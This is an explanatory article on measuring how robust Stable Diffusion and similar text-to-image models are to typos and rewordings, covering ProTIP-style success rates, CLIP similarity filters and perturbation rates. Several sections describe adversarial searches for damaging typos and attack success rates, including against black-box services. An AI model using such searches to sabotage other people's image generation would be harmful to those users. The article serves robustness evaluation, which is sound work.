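# Measuring how robust text-to-image diffusion models are to perturbed prompts

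## What is measured when a prompt is perturbed

A text-to-image model is a group of neural networks that together produce a picture from a written description, called the prompt. People make typos when they type prompts. Researchers call a small change like this a *perturbation* if it should leave the prompt's meaning clear to any human reader. Here, a model is robust if its pictures still match that meaning when the prompt is perturbed.

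Two papers set out the main ways of measuring this. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, searched for damaging typos. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *ProTIP*, drew typos at random and counted how many did no damage. Both teams worked mainly with Stable Diffusion, an open family of image generators that first appeared in 2022, so their numbers describe models of that period. Newer generators still have the weakness, at least for rewordings. In *MetaLogic* (2025), Flux.dev and DALL-E 3 often drew mismatched pictures from prompts with the same logical content. The mismatch rate was 54% for rewordings by the commutative law, which only swaps the order of two terms, and 86% for the distributive law.

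The concern here is incorrect images, not forbidden ones. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between adversarial attacks, which cause incorrect results, and jailbreaks, which make a model produce unsafe content.

### From prompt to picture

The running example is a 12-word prompt from Zhang and colleagues: "A white dog plays with a red ball on the green grass".

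Stable Diffusion first passes the prompt through a tokeniser, which cuts the text into pieces from a fixed list and replaces each piece (a token) with a number. The tokeniser comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) says that CLIP puts the text in lower case and uses byte-pair encoding with a list of about 49,000 pieces. Byte-pair encoding builds its list by repeatedly merging the neighbouring characters that occur together most often, so frequent words tend to get a piece of their own, while rare strings tend to be split into several.

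CLIP's text encoder next turns the prompt into the vectors that steer image generation. *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) notes that CLIP uses only the vector at the end-of-sentence marker when it compares a caption with an image, while Stable Diffusion uses the vectors for all the tokens. Two prompts can therefore have similar end-of-sentence vectors and still steer the image differently.

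The picture itself starts as random noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion. An autoencoder compresses images into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent space, and the diffusion model works there because working on pixels costs far more. In training, the procedure adds noise to a compressed image and the network learns to predict that noise. Its inputs are the noisy version *z*ₜ, the step number *t* and the caption's vectors τ(*y*), and training minimises the average squared error:

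L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(*z*ₜ, *t*, τ(*y*))‖²

To make a new picture, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each of many steps (25 to 1,000 in diffusion models of that time). A decoder then expands the result to full size in a single pass.

The prompt enters at these denoising steps through cross-attention, which computes softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)·*V*. Here *Q* comes from the half-finished image, *K* and *V* come from the prompt's vectors, and *d* is the dimension of the vectors in *Q* and *K*. Each region of the half-finished image gets a mix of the tokens' content, weighted by how well each token matches that region. The denoiser never receives the prompt's letters, so a typo can affect the image only by changing the vectors that the tokeniser and encoder produce.

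A typo can change how the tokeniser splits a word. "Dog" is common enough that it very likely has its own token, but "daog" very likely doesn't, so the tokeniser has to assemble it from shorter pieces, whose vectors the encoder learned from other words. Gao and colleagues say that character-level edits force the tokeniser to process several unrelated vectors in place of the original one. Some typos have no effect, though. CLIP's tokeniser puts everything in lower case, so a stray capital inside a word cannot change a picture from Stable Diffusion, even though Gao and colleagues include changes of case in their list of typos.

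An odd split need not ruin the picture either, because the encoder processes the whole sequence and the surrounding words may be enough to recover the sense. Still, there is decent evidence that the encoder is a weak point. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used a search to find a damaging single-character edit for each item in a set of news texts, and CLIP classified only 44.5% of the edited texts under the right topic. After they retrained the text encoder to keep the vectors of altered text close to those of clean text, the figure rose to 63.3%. Stable Diffusion also produced better pictures from prompts with altered characters when it used the retrained encoder, so at least part of the damage happens before denoising begins.

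### One prompt, many pictures

A number called the seed determines the random noise that the model starts from. With the same prompt, seed and settings, the model generates the same picture, but with a new seed the dog may face the other way or the ball may be missing. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a text-to-image model as a function from prompts to probability distributions over images, Pr(*Y* | *X* = *x*), as do Gao and colleagues.

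This makes it much harder to show that a perturbation did harm than it is for an image classifier, where a changed label is enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clean dog prompt gives a bad picture for one seed in ten. If someone tries 50 typos that have no effect and generates one picture for each, about five of the pictures will be bad, and the typos in those prompts will appear to have caused it.

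If a clean prompt and a misspelt one share a seed and the misspelt one gives a worse picture, the typo caused the difference. But the same typo may improve the picture for another seed, so testing whether the misspelt prompt gives worse pictures in general requires a set of pictures from each prompt.

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of ignoring the variation between images generated from the same prompt. On 20 prompts from each of two collections, they compared a search for damaging typos that relied on a single image with one that compared sets of images. The typos from the set-based search lowered the match between image and prompt further. The rates in *MetaLogic* come from comparing pairs of images, so they are also hard to interpret without knowing how often two images from one unchanged prompt would disagree.

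### Four ways to ask the question

Work on image classifiers supplies four standard questions about robustness, which Zhang and colleagues review before choosing one. Applied to prompts, they are:

- Does any harmful perturbation exist among those allowed?
- How small is the smallest harmful perturbation?
- How bad is the worst perturbation of a given size?
- What share of perturbations is harmful?

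A perturbation is *harmful* if a judge or a statistical test has found that it makes the model's images match the original prompt less well. Papers usually call it an adversarial example, even when nobody meant any harm. A valid perturbation that has not been found to have this effect is *harmless*.

Asking about existence, smallest size or worst damage means asking about extremes, and the usual tool is a search. Gao and colleagues pose the worst-damage question directly. They look for the altered prompt *c*′ that maximises the divergence between the images it produces and those of the original prompt *c*, subject to a limit on how far the text may move:

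max D( p(image | *c*′) ‖ p(image | *c*) ), with d(*c*, *c*′) ≤ ε

Asking for the share calls for random sampling instead. Zhang and colleagues define the probabilistic robustness of a prompt *x* as

R(*x*) = Σ Pr(*x*′) · I(*x*′)

where the sum runs over all valid perturbations *x*′, Pr(*x*′) is the chance that the random procedure produces *x*′, and I(*x*′) is 1 if *x*′ leaves the distribution of images unchanged and 0 if it doesn't. Their prose sometimes describes R as the proportion of adversarial examples, but the formula counts the harmless ones, so a high R is good. The definition is also stricter than the practice. Hardly any typo will leave the distribution *exactly* as it was, and what the authors actually test is whether the pictures from *x*′ match the original prompt less well.

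Because R depends on the weight Pr(*x*′), it is undefined until the procedure for generating typos is specified. A procedure that favours neighbouring keys can give a different R from one that inserts letters at random, so a robustness figure means very little without its perturbation procedure.

Zhang and colleagues give three reasons to prefer the share. Questions about extremes stop being informative once a harmful perturbation is found, because knowing that one exists doesn't show how robust the model is otherwise. The methods for answering those questions also scale badly to large models. Finally, every real application tolerates some risk, so it is enough to show that the risk is below a limit. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) builds the same tolerance into the training of classifiers, on the premise that a few rare events cause a disproportionate part of the problems.

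Gao and colleagues' results make the complaint fairly convincing for typos. Human judges found that their search succeeded on 70% to 86% of prompts, depending on the prompt collection, the kind of typo and the search objective. If most prompts have a harmful typo somewhere, asking whether one exists hardly distinguishes one model from another. Yet when the team altered important words by hand instead of searching, many of the altered prompts still produced correct pictures. They show two examples and report no count, so this evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the idea that harmful typos can be easy to find with a search and still uncommon among ordinary typing mistakes.

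The share of random perturbations that are harmful doesn't measure how a model fares against a deliberate attacker. If 99% of random typos in a prompt are harmless, a user who makes one typo runs a 1% risk, but an attacker who tries 300 has about a 95% chance of hitting at least one harmful typo (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A guided search needs far fewer attempts, and Gao and colleagues averaged between 12 and 21 trial prompts per target. This kind of search works even in what Wei and colleagues call the black-box setting, where an attacker can observe only the finished images.

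*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) assigns worst-case measures to malicious settings and security, and the share to benign settings and reliability. Zhao also co-wrote ProTIP, so this isn't an independent endorsement, but the division seems right. Someone typing a prompt has little reason to sabotage their own picture, but a service that builds prompts from strangers' text may receive malicious input.

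A model that withstands a large share of perturbations may still fail on the worst ones. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods across 229 image classifiers. Training on worst-case inputs usually improved both this share and worst-case robustness, whereas training aimed at the share led to lower worst-case robustness but better accuracy on clean inputs. The benchmark does not include image generators, so the pattern may not hold for them.

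### Three rates

Three percentages come up in this field, and they are easy to mix up.

The *success rate* is the share of randomly drawn perturbations that are harmless for a given prompt, model and perturbation rate (the fraction of the prompt's words that are perturbed). It estimates the probabilistic robustness R, the probability that a perturbation drawn this way is harmless.

The *acceptable-image rate* is the share of individual images that meet a fixed standard, counted across all perturbations and seeds. For the dog prompt, the standard might be that the picture shows a white dog, a red ball and green grass.

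The *attack success rate* is the share of prompts for which a search finds a harmful perturbation. A high rate means low robustness, the reverse of the other two measures.

The table below shows how the first two can differ. The misspellings come from Zhang and colleagues, but the two models and all the counts are invented. Each model generates 20 images for each version of the prompt.

| Version of the prompt | Model A: acceptable images out of 20 | Model B: acceptable images out of 20 |
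|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 10 |
| dog → daog | 17 | 10 |
| red → rad | 18 | 9 |
| grass → garss | 18 | 11 |
| ball → bll | 4 | 10 |
| white → whote | 17 | 10 |
| **Acceptable-image rate** (five perturbed versions) | 74 of 100 = 74% | 50 of 100 = 50% |
| **Success rate** | 4 of 5 = 80% | 5 of 5 = 100% |

For Model A, "bll" is clearly harmful because the number of acceptable pictures falls from 18 to 4. The other differences are well within what a change of seeds could produce, so the other four typos count as harmless. Model B has no harmful typos, and its success rate is perfect, but it is a worse model because it gets the picture wrong half the time, with or without a typo.

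The two rates give conflicting results because they are measured against different standards. The success rate compares each model with its own performance on the clean prompt, so a model that already performs poorly has less room to get worse. The acceptable-image rate holds both models to the same standard, but it also counts failures that the typos didn't cause. It is probably the more useful rate for choosing a model for users who type carelessly, while isolating the effect of the typos requires the success rate and the clean-prompt result.

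The attack success rate would give yet another result for Model A, because it counts this prompt as successfully attacked if the search finds "bll", regardless of the four harmless typos.

### The order of work

A measurement of the success rate, along the lines that Zhang and colleagues follow, goes like this:

1. Choose the model, its settings and a prompt, for instance the one about the white dog.
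2. Choose the random procedure that makes the typos, and set the perturbation rate.
3. Draw a perturbed prompt, and discard it if its meaning has drifted too far from the original.
4. Generate images from the original prompt and from the perturbed one, with several seeds each.
5. Score every image against the *original* prompt, for example with the CLIP score, which is 100 times the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the text and the image, with negative values set to zero.
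6. Test whether the scores from the perturbed prompt are lower than chance would explain, and label the perturbation harmful or harmless.
7. Return to step 3 with a new perturbation, and keep a running estimate of the success rate and its margin of error. Stop when the estimate meets the verification target (a required lower limit on the success rate, with the confidence at which it must hold) or when the budget runs out.
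8. Repeat the whole procedure for other prompts, and only then compare models, perturbation rates or defences.

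## Choosing perturbations that keep the meaning

A measured success rate only describes robustness if the perturbed prompts still mean what the original meant. Suppose a typo turns the dog's red ball into a red bell and the model draws a bell. The model followed its prompt, but the measurement compares the picture with the original prompt and records a failure. A good random procedure has to rarely change the prompt's meaning, produce changes that people plausibly make, and be easy to sample from. No kind of perturbation does well on all three.

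### Kinds of perturbation

Zhang and colleagues sort perturbations by whether they change characters, words, whole sentences or a mixture of these. Their experiments use the five character edits at the top of the table below. Gao and colleagues use three broader rules, called typo, glyph and phonetic. The last two examples in the table are invented.

| Kind | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | Add a random letter | dog → daog |
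| Substitute | Replace a letter with a random one | red → rad |
| Swap | Exchange two letters | grass → garss |
| Delete | Drop a letter | ball → bll |
| Keyboard error | Replace a letter with one from a nearby key | white → whote |
| Typo | Make any of seven slips, such as repeating a letter | sky → skky |
| Glyph | Replace a character with one that looks similar | red → rêd |
| Phonetic | Respell the word so that it sounds similar | red → read |
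| Word-level | Replace a word with a synonym | grass → lawn |
| Sentence-level | Rephrase the sentence | On the green grass, a white dog plays with a red ball |

Random character edits are appealing mainly because they are easy to generate. Zhang and colleagues take theirs from TextAttack, an open-source toolkit for attacking language models. The procedure picks one of the five edits at random, applies it at a random place, and repeats until it has changed enough words. It requires no grammar or language model, and anyone can rerun it.

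These random choices also determine the weights Pr(*x*′) in the definition of R, which can be uneven. Suppose the procedure has picked the word "dog", and all five edits and all positions are equally likely. There are 3 possible deletions, so "dg" has a 1 in 15 chance. An insertion can put any of 26 letters into any of 4 gaps, so "daog" has a 1 in 520 chance. If "dg" is harmful, it lowers the success rate about 35 times as much as "daog" would, and this ratio isn't based on how people type.

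Keyboard errors are probably the most realistic of the five, because a typist is more likely to hit a neighbouring key than a random letter. The typo rule of Gao and colleagues covers inserted, replaced, swapped and deleted characters, as well as stray spaces, wrong capitals and repeated letters.

Glyph changes preserve the meaning well for human readers, who may not notice them. But few people type "ê" for "e" by accident on an English keyboard, so these changes are more typical of deliberately disguised text. Phonetic changes are more believable mistakes, because people do spell by ear. Sampling either kind requires a list of look-alike characters or similar-sounding spellings, and the result depends on what is in the list.

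The number of changed characters is a poor guide to how much damage a perturbation does. In one set of searches by Gao and colleagues, glyph attacks changed about 2 characters per prompt on average, typo attacks 2 to 3, and phonetic attacks 5 to 6. Yet when they perturbed equal shares of the words in a set of photo captions, glyph changes reduced the match between image and prompt fastest and phonetic changes slowest. They suggest that a glyph change completely disrupts the original word's vector.

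Word-level and sentence-level changes can be ordinary differences in wording as well as mistakes. A prompt that says "lawn" should produce much the same picture as one that says "grass", and no spellchecker will remove the difference. These changes are very realistic but hard to sample. There is no complete list of the ways to rephrase a prompt, so the experimenter usually has a language model write some, and Pr(*x*′) then depends on which rephrasings that model tends to produce. Fixed rules, like the swaps of two terms in MetaLogic, avoid this problem but cover only a small part of how people vary their wording.

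### How a small edit changes the meaning

The "ball" and "bell" example comes from Zhang and colleagues, and changing one letter of a short word commonly produces another word. "Ball" has 100 possible one-letter substitutions (4 positions times 25 letters), and at least 15 of them spell another English word, including "bull", "wall" and "bald". Realistic typos have the same problem, because hitting the key next to "l" can turn "ball" into "balk". "Grass" is safer, though changing one letter can still turn it into "glass" or "brass".

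Deleting a letter can leave a string that fits several words. "Bll" could be ball, bell, bill or bull, and a reader settles on "ball" only because the rest of the prompt describes a dog playing with it on the grass. If typos also garble "dog" and "grass", the reader loses that context.

Word substitution can fail much more badly. Gao and colleagues tried two methods that other researchers had built to attack text classifiers. BERTAttack uses BERT, a language model, to propose words that fit the context, while PWWS takes synonyms from a lexical database. The team combined both with its own search objective:

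| Original | BERTAttack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|
| A red ball on green grass | A red field on green grass | A red orchis on green grass |
| A white cat sleeping on a windowsill | A green cat sleeping on a windowsill | A white guy sleeping on a windowsill |
| A wooden chair sitting in the sand | A wooden camera sitting in the sand | A wooden chairwoman sitting in the baroness |

BERTAttack's replacements fit the grammar but don't necessarily keep the meaning. "Green" can replace "white" in almost any sentence, for example. The PWWS replacements seem to be synonyms for the wrong sense of the original word. "Cat" is old slang for a man, and "chair" can mean the person who runs a meeting. "Baroness" probably comes from the novelist George Sand, who was Baroness Dudevant.

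Synonym swaps cause less trouble in sentiment classification, where a program decides whether a text such as a film review is favourable, than in image generation. Gao and colleagues point out that only the overall sentiment counts in classification, so one ambiguous word hardly affects the result. For example, a review is just as favourable if a swap turns the hero's pet into a "guy". An image, however, has to show the particular things the prompt names, in the right colours. Gao and colleagues add that a less common synonym often has several meanings, and that the image model is likely to draw the wrong one. For these reasons they left word-level attacks out of their main experiments.

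Synonyms therefore need strict checking, but they are probably still worth using. The swaps in the table came from a search for the most damaging ones, and the easiest way to weaken the match with "a white cat" is to change the prompt so that it no longer mentions a white cat. Randomly drawn synonyms would probably preserve the meaning more often.

### The CLIP similarity filter

In research on image classifiers, it is easy to keep perturbations small: the experimenter limits how far the pixel values may move. Text has no equally natural measure of distance, as "ball" and "bell" show. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure distance between vectors. CLIP's text encoder *T* turns the original prompt *x* and the perturbed prompt *x*′ into one vector each, and the procedure keeps *x*′ only if

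cos(*T*(*x*), *T*(*x*′)) = *T*(*x*)·*T*(*x*′) / (‖*T*(*x*)‖ ‖*T*(*x*′)‖) ≥ γ

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. If the similarity is below the threshold γ, the procedure discards the typo as invalid and draws another. The success rate then estimates the share of harmless typos among those that pass:

R_γ(*x*) = Σ Pr(*x*′)·I(*x*′) / Σ Pr(*x*′), with both sums over the *x*′ that pass the filter

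Changing γ changes the population of typos, so the success rate can change even when the model stays the same. The ProTIP paper gives no value for γ, although the team published its code.

To set the threshold, Zhang and colleagues refer to a method from *PerturbScore* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023). The method measures how strongly a word swap disturbs a classifier, but they describe it as finding the largest shift in vector space that still preserves a text's meaning.

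Li and colleagues worked with versions of BERT trained to classify news items or film reviews. For each text, they proceeded as follows:

1. They swapped some of the words and recorded how far the classifier's output moved.
2. They went back to the original words and added a shift δ directly to the vectors that represent them.
3. They raised a limit ε on the length of δ in steps of 0.01. At each step they used the classifier's gradients to look for the most disruptive shift within the limit.
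4. They stopped when a shift moved the output about as far as the word swap had, and recorded ε.

They then trained a second network to predict ε from the text and its swapped words. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.95 with the recorded values, compared with 0.58 to 0.68 for counting the changed words.

This procedure never tests whether the meaning survived. In one of the paper's examples, a news item about Apple recalling laptop batteries, five random swaps included replacing "Apple" with "Overcast", "cooperation" with "striker" and "said" with "rewarded". The result is nonsense, but BERT still classified it as science and technology with 90% confidence. A swap can thus destroy the meaning and barely change the classifier's output, while a legible typo might change it a lot.

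There are also practical obstacles. Li and colleagues tested word swaps but not typos. Their ε is a length in BERT's vector space, whereas γ is a cosine between CLIP vectors. Their predictor also transferred poorly between kinds of text. When they trained it on news and tested it on film reviews, its rank correlation was 0.644, hardly better than the 0.635 from counting changed words. Short image prompts differ from news even more than film reviews do.

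So PerturbScore can't supply γ as it stands. It would be more defensible to have people label a few hundred perturbed prompts as "same meaning" or "different meaning", choose the γ that best separates the two groups, and publish that value.

### Does the filter flatter the model?

Even with a well-chosen threshold, the filter can discard typos that every human reader would understand. Stable Diffusion's text encoder is itself a CLIP encoder, so the filter measures a typo's effect on the same kind of network that the typo has to disturb to spoil the picture. If a typo greatly changes the encoder's output, the similarity is low and the filter discards the typo as a change of meaning.

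For example, suppose 20 of 100 legible typos are harmful, so the success rate is 80%. If the filter discards 12 of the harmful typos and 4 of the harmless ones, 76 of the remaining 84 are harmless. The measured success rate rises to about 90%, even though the model has not improved.

Some evidence suggests that this happens. Gao and colleagues found that as the CLIP similarity between the original and perturbed prompts fell, so did the match between the image and the original prompt. For typos on one prompt collection, they report slopes from 0.21 to 0.46, depending on the search objective. But each data point averages all prompts at one perturbation rate, and changing more words lowers both quantities. The pattern therefore doesn't prove that, among single-word typos, those with low similarity are the harmful ones. Abad Rocamora and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They retrained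 the encoder to keep the vectors of altered text close to the originals, which also improved the pictures.

The filter and generator overlap only partly, though, because a CLIP comparison normally uses only the end-of-sentence vector. A typo could greatly change the vectors for "ball", which also affect the image, but hardly change the end-of-sentence vector, and the filter would then let it through. The success rate is therefore probably biased upward, by an unknown amount.

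A lower γ would discard fewer legible typos, but it would also let "bell" pass more easily. "A red bell" is an ordinary phrase, and one changed word in 12 may not move the sentence vector much. Other similarity measures clearly score bad swaps too high. For the news item about Apple, Li and colleagues report similarities of 0.880 and 0.947 on two standard scales after the five nonsensical swaps. On the same scales, five swaps that an attack method had chosen for their similarity to the originals scored 0.889 and 0.951. CLIP may behave differently. Zhang and colleagues don't report its similarities for "bell", "bll" and "daog", but anyone with the encoder could compute them in seconds.

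If "bell" does pass, the model draws bells, the test labels the perturbation harmful, and the success rate falls. This error makes the model look less robust and discarding the typos makes it look more robust, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. The filter can also distort a comparison between generators with different text encoders, because removing the typos that disturb CLIP most favours generators that rely on CLIP.

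A test that takes fairly little effort would show how serious the problem is. The experimenter records what share of typos the filter discards, has people read a random sample of the discarded typos, and generates images from the legible ones. If these legible discarded typos are harmful more often than the typos that passed, the filter has inflated the success rate.

### Checks that don't rely on CLIP

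The simplest alternative is to check each typo against a dictionary and reject it if it is an English word, which removes "bell" and keeps "daog". This takes almost no compute and doesn't depend on the generator. But it would also reject "rad" and "read", which Zhang and colleagues and Gao and colleagues use as examples of valid perturbations of "red", and it can't detect whether the original word is still recoverable from "bll". It is useless for synonyms because "lawn" and "camera" are both English words.

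A language model can compare the full sentences. The best recent evidence on this comes from outside image generation. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked models that make choices, such as whether a message is spam or which tool suits a request. To find out how many apparent successes were real, they had two other language models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answer each altered question without seeing the reference answer. They counted a success only if both models still gave that answer.

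The check removed 42% to 74% of the apparent successes, depending on the model. On Jev, the model the team used to construct the attacks, the attack success rate fell from 69.7% to 36.6%. On five other models, it fell from 39–52% to 12–23%.

Attack success rates varied a lot with the kind of perturbation. The table gives the rates on Jev for two of the datasets, sentences from film reviews and exam-style knowledge questions.

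| Method | Kind of change | Film reviews: before → after check | Knowledge questions: before → after check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Character | 22.4% → 18.4% | 52.9% → 11.8% |
| Charmer | Character | 94.9% → 59.2% | 95.1% → 28.4% |
| TextFooler | Word | 30.6% → 12.2% | 83.8% → 6.9% |
| SememePSO | Word | 64.3% → 13.3% | 92.2% → 19.1% |
| SCPN | Sentence | 12.2% → 1.0% | 25.5% → 2.0% |

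On film reviews, most successful character edits passed the check, but most successful word and sentence changes didn't. On knowledge questions, most successful attacks failed the check for every method. Image prompts seem closer to the knowledge questions, because a single word can determine the right answer. If so, a careless choice of perturbations could also produce many false failures in image generation. However, these attacks were found by search, and random typos may change the meaning less often.

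These figures only approximate how often the meaning changed. The two checking models may answer wrongly because the question is too hard for them or because the typo affects them too, which makes a valid attack look invalid. An invalid attack can also look valid, because the answer can stay the same when the meaning has changed, just as "a green cat" leaves the tone of a review intact.

Lan and colleagues dealt with the second problem by having GPT-5 compare the original and edited texts directly for the attacks in their final benchmark. GPT-5 rejected any change in facts, entities, quantities, relations, conditions or intent, but allowed spelling errors that a reader could recover from. People then made the final decision on every altered text. One edit in the benchmark changed "god awful" to "god aiful", which is still legible, yet four of the six models used to select attacks then classified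 the review as positive instead of negative.

This direct comparison suits image prompts better than the answer check, since a prompt has no reference answer. It also takes much less compute than generating dozens of images per typo. The checking model should be different from the generator's text encoder, or the check becomes circular again. The checking model may also recover garbled words better than people do, in which case it will accept typos that most readers couldn't decipher.

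Human readers are the standard for judging whether a perturbation keeps the meaning, because the definition of a perturbation refers to what a reader would understand. But they can't read every pair of original and perturbed prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested about 400 perturbations on each of 36 prompts, or about 14,400 pairs for a single model and perturbation rate. A language model can judge all the pairs while people judge a random sample, so that the experimenter can report how often the two disagree. The readers should see the perturbed prompt first and write down what they think it describes, because almost anyone who has already seen "ball" will accept "bll" as meaning the same thing.

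## Setting the perturbation rate

Once the random procedure produces typos that keep the prompt's meaning, the experimenter has to decide how many words to change in each prompt. Papers usually report this as a percentage, which can be misleading because the procedure can only change a whole number of words.

### From a percentage to a number of words

The perturbation rate is

r = *k* / *n*

where *k* is the number of perturbed words and *n* is the number of words in the prompt. The dog prompt has 12 words, so a nominal rate of 10% asks for 1.2 perturbed words. The procedure can perturb one word, which makes the real rate 8.3%, or two, which makes it 16.7%.

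Zhang and colleagues write that their procedure repeats its edits until the prompt reaches the 10% rate. Taken literally, this would mean changing a second word, since one word is only 8.3%. But every example they print has one changed word, so they probably rounded down. TextAttack, the toolkit that supplied their edits, includes both ways of rounding. Its *Augmenter Class*, which generates altered copies of a text, rounds down but always changes at least one word. A separate constraint caps the number of modified words and rounds up, so it would allow two. A comment in the constraint's code warns that a percentage limit might not make sense for very short texts.

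The table shows what each convention does with a nominal 10%.

| Words in the prompt | 10% of the words | Rounding down, at least one | Rounding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 word (20%) | 1 word (20%) |
| 12 | 1.2 | 1 word (8.3%) | 2 words (16.7%) |
| 19 | 1.9 | 1 word (5.3%) | 2 words (10.5%) |
| 40 | 4 | 4 words (10%) | 4 words (10%) |

With rounding down, the five-word prompt has almost four times the actual rate of the 19-word prompt under the same setting. Raising the nominal rate from 10% to 15% also doesn't change the dog prompt's actual rate, because 1.8 still rounds down to one.

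This affects many real prompts. *DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022) contains 1.8 million unique prompts that people typed into Stable Diffusion on a public chat server. The most common lengths were around 6 to 12 tokens. A word takes at least one token, so these prompts have at most about 12 words, and a single typo gives most of them a perturbation rate above 8%.

Even when the real rates match, long prompts get more typos than short ones. At exactly 10%, a 10-word prompt has one typo and a 40-word prompt has four. If each typo independently had a 10% chance of doing harm, the short prompt would be unharmed 90% of the time, but the long one only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). But a long prompt may describe the same object several times, so each typo may matter less, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

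Stable Diffusion cuts off prompts after 75 tokens, and Wang and colleagues found a spike in prompt lengths at that limit. A typo past the limit can't affect the picture, but one near the start can split a word into extra tokens and push the last words over the limit, so the picture may lose something that was spelt correctly.

The word count *n* also needs a definition. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2023) counts punctuation marks as terms, and the comma was the most frequent term in all three of its prompt collections. It appeared in about three quarters of the DiffusionDB prompts. By that count, a 12-word prompt with four commas has 16 terms, so 10% of *n* is 1.6 instead of 1.2.

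The simplest remedy is to report *k* and *n* for each prompt, counted from the perturbed text, because the actual rate can differ from the setting. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) tested language models on legal questions with typos every two, three or four words. Its printed example of the four-word setting includes a sentence with typos in 7 of its 17 words, or 41% rather than 25%.

### Drawing the perturbations

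The perturbation rate sets how many words to change. Zhang and colleagues apply their random character edits until they have changed that many words. If the result duplicates an earlier perturbation, they discard it and draw again.

The description doesn't specify whether the second word gets a newly drawn kind of edit or the same kind as the first. By default, TextAttack also counts two edits to the same word as two changed words, so the real perturbation rate can be lower than the setting. If a 20% setting calls for two edits to the 12-word dog prompt and every word is equally likely to be chosen, both edits hit the same word 1 time in 12. Only one word then changes, which is a real rate of 8.3%. An optional constraint prevents repeated changes to a word.

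Discarding duplicates gives common perturbations less weight than Pr(*x*′) gives them in the definition of R. If all five edits, words and positions are equally likely, a single draw has a 1 in 180 chance of turning "dog" into "dg". That perturbation would turn up about twice in 400 draws, but the procedure counts it only once. An experimenter who wants to estimate R as defined should keep the duplicates and reuse the first verdict for each, which requires no new images.

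How many different perturbations are there? *How to Write a Spelling Corrector* gives the number of single edits to a word of *n* letters as 54*n* + 25. That includes replacing each letter with itself, so the number of real edits is 53*n* + 25. The dog prompt has 41 letters in 12 words:

| Edit | Ways to edit a word of *n* letters | Ways to edit the dog prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a letter | *n* | 41 |
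| Swap two neighbouring letters | *n* − 1 | 29 |
| Substitute another letter | 25*n* | 1,025 |
| Insert a letter | 26(*n* + 1) | 1,378 |
| **Total** | 53*n* + 25 | 2,473 |

Keyboard errors add nothing to the total, since each is also a substitution. Some edits give the same result, such as deleting either "l" from "ball", and swapping the two "l"s changes nothing. After removing duplicates and edits that change nothing, 2,426 distinct perturbations remain. Two of them delete the word "a", and others turn a word into a different English word, so the number of valid perturbations is somewhat smaller.

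For two changed words with one edit each, the count is the sum over all 66 pairs of words of the product of their individual counts:

Σ_{i<j} *N*ᵢ*N*ⱼ ≈ 2.7 million

where *N*ᵢ is the number of distinct edits to word *i*. If both words must get the same kind of edit, the number falls to about 1.3 million.

With 20 images for each perturbed prompt, testing every one-word perturbation would take about 48,500 images, which requires a lot of computation but is possible for a single prompt. Testing every two-word perturbation would take 53 million images, so sampling is the only practical option. The 400 perturbations per prompt that Zhang and colleagues tested would cover about 16% of the one-word perturbations but only 0.015% of the two-word perturbations.

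### What the rate leaves out

The rate counts a word as perturbed whether one letter has changed or all of them have. The usual measure of how much a word has changed is the *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. "Daog", "rad", "bll" and "whote" are each at distance 1 from the original word. "Garss" is at distance 2 from "grass", because swapping two letters takes two operations. The Damerau-Levenshtein distance counts a swap of neighbouring letters as one operation, so a paper should state which distance it uses.

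One edit per word is a reasonable default. *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) reports that most spelling errors are single-letter changes. The developer of After the Deadline, a spelling and grammar checker, found that the intended word was within two edits of the misspelling in 96% of cases and three edits away in another 1.5%. This count also treats a swap as one edit.

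The rate also doesn't account for which word contains the typo. A typo in "dog" could remove the dog from the picture, while a typo in "the" probably does nothing. Many words in real prompts affect style more than subject. Of the 50 most frequent terms in the logs that Xie and colleagues studied, 25 describe form, such as "detailed" and "cinematic", and only 9 describe the subject. A typo in "cinematic" may change a picture's style without removing any of the content the user asked for.

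In this invented example, three procedures each change exactly one word of the dog prompt. Typos in the five function words ("a", "with", "a", "on" and "the") never do harm, and a single edit to one of the other seven words does harm 24% of the time.

| Procedure | Perturbation rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One edit to any word | 8.3% | 86% |
| One edit to a content word | 8.3% | 76% |
| Two edits to a content word (harmful 40% of the time) | 8.3% | 60% |

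The first figure is 100% minus 7/12 of 24%. The gap between the first two procedures could easily arise in practice, because the usage example for TextAttack's augmenter turns on a constraint that protects function words. Two teams using the same toolkit and nominal rate could get success rates ten points apart for the same model.

An experimenter should report the number of changed words, the number of edits per word, the average Levenshtein distance and any protected words. Recording which word each typo changed takes little extra work and lets the experimenter calculate a separate success rate for each word.

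### Damage at rates from 0% to 100%

Gao and colleagues measured how damage grows with the perturbation rate in Stable Diffusion. They used 50 prompts written by ChatGPT and 50 captions from the SBU Corpus, a collection of captioned photographs. They raised the rate from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, typically generated 15 images per prompt, and averaged their CLIP scores against the original prompt. They repeated this for the typo, glyph and phonetic rules, using random edits and searches with four different objectives. The searches perturbed the most influential words first and kept the most damaging of five attempts at each word.

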